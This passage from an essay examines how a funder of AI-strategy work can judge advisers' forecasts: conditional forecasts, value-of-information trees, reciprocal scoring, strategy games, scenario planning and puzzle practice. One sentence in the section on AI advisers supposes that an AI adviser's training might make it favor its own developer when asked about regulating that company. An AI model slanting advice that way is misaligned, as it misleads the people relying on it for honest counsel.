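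The charity evaluator GiveWell did a similar exercise on its own grants. Of the 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. GiveWell (2024) considered its score reasonable but thought its forecasting still needed a lot of work. Unlike most funders, both organizations can now say how far to trust their staff's probabilities, but they would need other evidence to say whether their staff choose the right grants.

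### When forecasting skill bears directly on a choice

Forecasting is still part of choosing, and sometimes advisers disagree only about a forecast. In the AI safety bill example, suppose both advisers agree on the two designs, the value of a good law and the odds of picking the right design today. They differ only on the chance that legislators will still be interested in a year, which one puts at 70 percent and the other at 30 percent. The officer should wait if the first figure is right and act now if the second is. The question is an ordinary political forecast with a one-year deadline, so she has good reason to follow the adviser with the better record on such questions.

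Many practical decisions depend mainly on one price, date or vote. These may include whether to hire staff before a law takes effect or to pay for computing power in advance. Coefficient Giving argues that explicit probabilities help with decisions partly because they make people's assumptions clear. A disagreement about what to do is sometimes a disagreement about one of these probabilities.

Advisers can also make forecasts that depend on an action. The officer might ask for the chance that a research group publishes a useful safety test within two years if she funds it, and the chance if she doesn't. She can score only one of the two forecasts for each group, but if she asks about 100 groups and funds 50, she can score 50 of each kind. An adviser who is accurate about both the funded and unfunded groups has shown some ability to predict what a grant will change, which is much closer to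 the skill the officer needs.

This works only if the funded and unfunded groups are otherwise similar. When people act because of what they already know, accurate conditional forecasts can favor the wrong choice. Suppose that new AI systems are equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. Legislators can see some of the warning signs, so they are more likely to pass a safety law if the systems are dangerous.

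| | Dangerous systems | Fairly safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 15% | 3% |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 20% | 4% |

The law reduces the risk by a quarter whether the systems are dangerous or fairly safe. But if it passes, the systems are probably dangerous, and the chance of an accident is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 3% = 13.8%. If it doesn't pass, the systems are probably fairly safe, and the chance is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.6%. A perfect forecaster would give these two figures. An officer who took the difference between them as the effect of the law would conclude that the law more than doubled the risk.

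She should instead ask how likely an accident would be with and without the law, given equally dangerous systems. An adviser can answer that, but nobody can score the answer by watching what happens in one country. Conditional forecasts are therefore most useful for repeated decisions, such as research grants, and least useful for a national AI law or an international treaty, where there may be only one case and officials act because of the danger they see.

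A forecasting record is still useful for ruling people out. An adviser who regularly misjudges which bills will pass or what companies will do next is unlikely to know what a new regulator would change. Someone who predicts these things well meets one requirement for giving good advice about the regulator, but the officer still has to check the others.

### AI systems as advisers

The officer could also consult an AI system, some of which now have impressive forecasting records. One has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people also compete. That is better evidence of forecasting skill than most human strategists can offer, although luck plays some part in a single season's result. But entrants only have to predict what will happen, without thinking of the options, estimating what would have happened otherwise or deciding how much a delay matters.

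OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the company's research priorities. Whether OpenAI lets an AI system set these priorities doesn't show how well the system would set them. OpenAI might leave the decision to people because it wants them to remain responsible for it, or because it doesn't know how to check whether an AI system's priorities would be better than its researchers'.

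An AI system could give the officer conditional forecasts for hundreds of possible grants in an afternoon, and it might suggest some grants that her advisers had missed. For each grant, she would still see only what happened after the choice she made. If she asked the system whether to fund a campaign to regulate the company that built it, she would also have to consider whether its training had made it favor that company, and she couldn't learn that from its results in the Metaculus Cup.

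## Can AI strategists be given better feedback?

The foundation officer can't find out this year how AI will have changed the world by 2050, but she may be able to help her advisers learn faster. Researchers have suggested asking better short-term questions, scoring answers to questions that no event will settle, and letting people practice where feedback is quick. All three give strategists more to learn from, though the problems they learn on still differ from the decisions the officer faces.

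### Naming the events that would change someone's mind

One method works backward from the distant question to earlier events that bear on it. An adviser who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent probably has some idea of which events would raise or lower her estimate. If she names them in advance and says how far each would move it, the officer can watch for them.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this with 21 experts, most of whom had worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. In interviews of about an hour, each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewers then usually asked for an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. They did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram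 that shows how each event would change the chances of later events and of extinction.

A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee, for example, had described AI leaving many people without control over some important part of their lives. From this, the writers asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country would do at least one of several specific things, such as keeping 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

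To find the questions most worth asking, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each one's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to tell them about the final outcome. If U is the final outcome and c is the nearer event, then

VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)].

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

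D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

A question that settled U completely would have the maximum VOI, which is −q × ln(q) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q). Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty about U that the answer would remove on average.

Here are three invented questions for the adviser who starts at 10 percent.

| Event | Chance of the event | Her estimate if it happens | Her estimate if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
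|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company loses control of an AI system for a week | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| An AI system seizes a country's weapons | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| The best score on a certain benchmark passes 80 percent | 50% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 0.04% |

For the first event, D is 0.154 if it happens and 0.017 if it doesn't, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. That is about 14 percent of the maximum, 0.325. The seizure of weapons would alarm her far more, but it is so unlikely that she will probably learn very little from the question. The benchmark question is the easiest to score, but she would learn almost nothing about catastrophe from either answer.

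### Nine times as informative

Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the tree questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, although only seven of them rated most of the website questions. Among questions due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = .025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

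The comparison gave the interview questions an advantage. Most of them had already been screened for informativeness by a group that included the same eight forecasters, whereas McCaslin and colleagues had picked the website questions for their popularity. People on those sites mostly choose questions that interest them, without considering what the answers imply about extinction. With only eight forecasters, one person can also shift the averages. The top-rated question due by 2030, the one about AI locking people out of elections and bank accounts, got much of its score from one forecaster's strong opinion. The highest-rated question of all, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly, had failed the earlier screening and came back only in a later survey.

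Even the good questions wouldn't settle much. The best one would remove about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and the best one due by 2030 would remove less than 4 percent. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average, they expected those due by 2030 to remove 0.63 percent of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9 percent for the later ones. Their top question, which would remove nearly 15 percent, was whether the world would still lack a safe form of artificial general intelligence in 2070. If these experts are right about what matters, little useful feedback will exist this decade, so careful interviewing can't give the officer much of it.

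A high VOI also shows only that people expect to change their minds, not that they should. An adviser who wrongly believes that benchmark scores predict catastrophe will rate benchmark questions as very informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking forecasters again after 2030 to see whether they changed their estimates as they said they would. The officer could do the same with her advisers. If one of them said that five quiet years would halve his estimate, but left it unchanged after those years passed, she could ask him why.

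To choose between two advisers, the officer needs questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. An accident that doubled both estimates, from 10 to 20 percent and from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, would teach each adviser something, but the estimates would still differ by a factor of 100. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also calculated how much each question should reduce disagreement. The result is negative when two people expect the answer to drive them further apart.

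### Clusters of questions

Since the officer can rarely learn much from one event, she could ask several short-term questions about the same larger issue. To learn whether a new regulator is working, she might ask whether it will hire 50 engineers in its first year, whether companies will hand over the test results it requests, and whether a court will uphold its first fine. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) similarly want organizations to link early warning signs systematically to long-run risks.

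The answers overlap. A hostile government could cut the regulator's budget and cause all three disappointments at once, in which case the second and third would add little information beyond the first. To measure this overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about every combination of answers to four of the best questions. That took 16 sets of estimates, and ten questions would take 1,024, so anyone using a large cluster has to guess most of the connections.

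### Rewarding people for predicting one another

A cluster of questions can show how the regulator is doing but not what would have happened without it. Reciprocal scoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor discussed as a way around long delays, can also reward careful answers to counterfactual questions like this. Organizers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict them is to work out the truth.

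*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the method to ask forecasters directly about cause and effect. They estimate what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and what would happen if it didn't. They don't have to allow for governments being more likely to act when things are already bad, the tendency that made the AI safety law look harmful in the earlier example.

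The first test used questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (p = .40), and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel (p = .03).

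*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, objects that this was closer to proxy scoring, in which people aim at a stand-in for the truth. The difference matters because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, which tied their forecasts, and those of anyone trying to match them, to the facts. When nobody will ever learn the answer, each group can only try to match the other's forecasts.

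Karger and colleagues tried that harder case in August 2020. Two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Assuming no new policy, their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Almost 379,000 people died in 2020, and another 317,000 died in the first nine months of 2021.

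The policy ranking could still have been right, since someone who underestimates the total can still know which measure would save the most lives. Later studies partly support the ranking. The teams thought a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, and research in Europe found that limits on large gatherings did little. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the orders in those studies were often looser than the one the teams had considered.

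Karger and colleagues also describe how the method could go wrong. Suppose three people must guess how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and all three win a prize if their answers match. They would win if they did serious research and all said 500 million, but also if they did none and all said zero. Karger and colleagues suggest including at least one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent, so that anyone who gives a lazy answer risks losing the prize.

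Diligent people can still share a mistake. Suppose two groups of strategists have relied on the same report and put the chance of some AI accident at 5 percent (the figures here are invented). An adviser in one group finds an error in the report and now believes the chance is 20 percent. She would get a perfect score for saying 5 percent, but she loses money if she says 20 percent, because that is 15 points from the other group's median.

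Karger and colleagues reply that in a large tournament somebody in the other group will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. With five people, that chance is 59 percent. A lone discoverer would also have to persuade enough colleagues to move the median. AI strategy is a small field in which people read the same reports, so the officer can't count on large groups or independent discoveries. After the Covid-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15 percent.

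*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' views of which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce risk most. Strategists could then get quick scores on almost everything the officer cares about. But reciprocal scoring is a kind environment mainly for learning what other skilled people think, so it would train newcomers to repeat any mistake that is widespread in the field.

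### Simulations and strategy games

Fire commanders learn partly from imagined fires, and strategists could also practice on events that haven't happened. In simulated experience, a person learns about chance by repeatedly drawing outcomes from a computer model instead of reading a percentage. The funder who picked proposals from a hat could simulate her year of grants a thousand times in a few minutes, with and without the effect of her money, to see how much her results depend on the money and how much on chance.

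The lesson applies to real grantmaking because chance works the same way on a computer as in the world. But nobody knows how governments and companies will respond to advanced AI, so the designers of a strategy game have to decide that themselves. In games such as Intelligence Rising and the tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, players typically take the parts of governments and AI companies, choose their moves, and learn from the organizers what happened next.

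Suppose the designers of one such game believe that a country that pauses AI development has an 80 percent chance of losing its lead, and they build that number into the game. A player who tries a pause in ten games will lose the lead in about eight and become convinced that pausing fails. Her feedback was fast, clear and plentiful, but it only reflected the designers' opinion. If the true chance is 30 percent, she is now worse informed than a beginner with no view, and more confident.

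The other players are a partial exception, because no designer writes their behavior. They misread one another and break promises, and a strategist who watches this may learn how easily an agreement can collapse. That lesson is useful only if real officials behave similarly, and they may not, because a researcher playing a president faces no voters and doesn't have to live with the consequences of a decision.

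Designers could run the same game with different rules and tell the players afterward. If a pause turns out badly whether the chance of losing the lead is 30 percent or 80 percent, the lesson depends less on that one assumption. Games may also help the officer even if their results aren't realistic, because a player under pressure may think of an option that neither of the officer's advisers has suggested. The officer can then judge that option by other means.

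### Near misses and imagined failures

Strategists can learn more from real events by also studying what nearly happened. In an invented example, AI companies report ten near misses in ten years and no disasters. If each near miss had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a disaster, the risk was about 2 percent a year, which someone counting only disasters would miss. But the 1 in 50 is itself a judgment. One strategist may see a near miss as proof that the safeguards work, and another as proof that they almost failed. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would get an annual risk of 0.1 percent from the same ten events.

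People can also ask how history might have gone if, say, every rival had copied Anthropic's pledge to pause. This can reveal causes they overlooked, but their answers come from the same beliefs that produced their forecasts. According to Tetlock and colleagues, critics of forecasting tournaments say that nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. If an AI catastrophe didn't happen, nobody would know how lucky the world had been to avoid that either.

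In Klein's premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. The exercise provides no feedback by itself because the failure is imaginary, but the officer could add some by keeping the list. If an adviser writes that the regulator will fail because it can't recruit engineers, the officer can turn this into a question about how many it will have hired after a year. If the regulator later runs into trouble, she can check who foresaw the reason. She would also have to count the warnings that didn't come true.

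### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners ask how a strategy would do in several plausible futures instead of only the most likely one. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for AI alongside forecasting, because neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. A planner picks a few uncertain features of the world, such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. Two features with three possibilities each give nine scenarios, few enough to think through one by one.

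The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. In a study of European competition law that Convergence Analysis describes, Hua and Belfield chose features that could combine in 486 ways, so they mostly considered the features separately. Considering them separately can hide how they interact. For example, someone might want general AI to arrive late if it is hard to make safe, but soon if it is easy. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features with more than 15 million combinations and used experts' forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis points out that the scenarios are only as good as those forecasts.

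Writing scenarios doesn't tell strategists whether they are right, and a planner who covers enough futures is almost certain to include something close to what happens. Scenarios improve feedback mainly by helping strategists choose what to forecast. Suppose a new regulator would need five years to become effective, while safety research would be useful much sooner. The officer's decision then depends largely on whether general AI is more than five years away. She can ask her advisers which signs would appear in the next year or two if general AI were close, and score their forecasts of those signs.

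### Practicing on puzzles

Another option is to practice general reasoning on puzzles with answers that anyone can check. Kahneman and Klein give a well-known example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. About half the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones.

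The solution to a puzzle shows immediately and indisputably whether an answer is right. Strategists rarely get such feedback in their work. After many hard puzzles, a strategist might learn to check her first answer, notice sooner that she is stuck, or judge how likely she is to be right. She could collect hundreds of scored judgments in a few weeks by writing down that probability before looking at each solution.

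People may not keep these habits outside the puzzles. In Kahneman's first experiment with Amos Tversky, experts in statistics and research methods, including two textbook authors, chose sample sizes by intuition and got them wrong. They knew the relevant rules but didn't apply them. If specialists can make this mistake in their own field, a few weeks of puzzles may do little to help someone weighing an AI treaty. The Good Judgment Project is more encouraging, since training in probability made its volunteers better at forecasting real events.

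Trainers could test puzzles in the same way, by giving them to a random half of a group of strategists and comparing the two halves' forecasts a year later. Better forecasts from the half that did the puzzles would show that the practice had carried over to forecasting, but not that it had carried over to strategy. A puzzle solver is told what to find and knows that an answer exists, whereas the officer can't be sure there is one.

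### The pull of what can be scored

Scoring also encourages strategists to spend their time on whatever earns points. The tournaments that produced the superforecasters already favored questions that suit scoring. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organizers wanted quick feedback, so they chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that question writers thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the benefits of their methods probably shrink toward zero as events become rarer. Nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

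The forecasting websites may show the same pull. McCaslin and colleagues labeled the websites' AI questions and the interview questions by topic. Concrete harms from AI made up 7 percent of the labels for the websites' questions and 20 percent for the interview questions. Alignment made up 12 and 20 percent. This isn't clear proof, because most of the interviewees were unusually worried about AI and would have asked about these subjects anyway. But McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the interview questions are less fun to forecast, since many are long and technical.

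Some of a question's meaning can also be lost in the wording. The question writers sometimes dropped conditions or moved thresholds so that an event would be neither too likely nor too unlikely. To decide whether a safe general AI exists in 2070, they had to rely partly on surveys of experts, so a forecaster could score well by predicting what experts will believe, even if the experts are wrong.

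Tetlock and colleagues answer that short-term accuracy is valuable for spotting warning signs. In their example, an alarm that catches half of all real threats would also go off for 16 percent of false ones if it were roughly as accurate as superforecasters, and for 31 percent if it were as accurate as ordinary forecasters. These figures assume questions like those in the tournaments, so they may not hold for rare disasters. The officer also can't tell from them how many false alarms to accept, because that depends on what she would lose by acting needlessly or by failing to act.

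The harm scoring does depends on what the officer uses the scores for. Suppose an adviser can spend a month either forecasting 50 benchmark results or reading a bill that would create a new regulator. If her job depends on her Brier score, she will forecast the benchmarks, and nobody may notice that the bill gives the regulator no power to demand information. Without scores, though, she might spend the month writing an essay to impress other strategists.

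The officer can reduce the problem by first asking what would change her decision, and only then having someone write questions. She could also pay for work like reading the bill without trying to score it. Or she could let advisers keep their scores private and use them only to learn. They would then have little reason to chase points, but she couldn't use the scores to choose between advisers.
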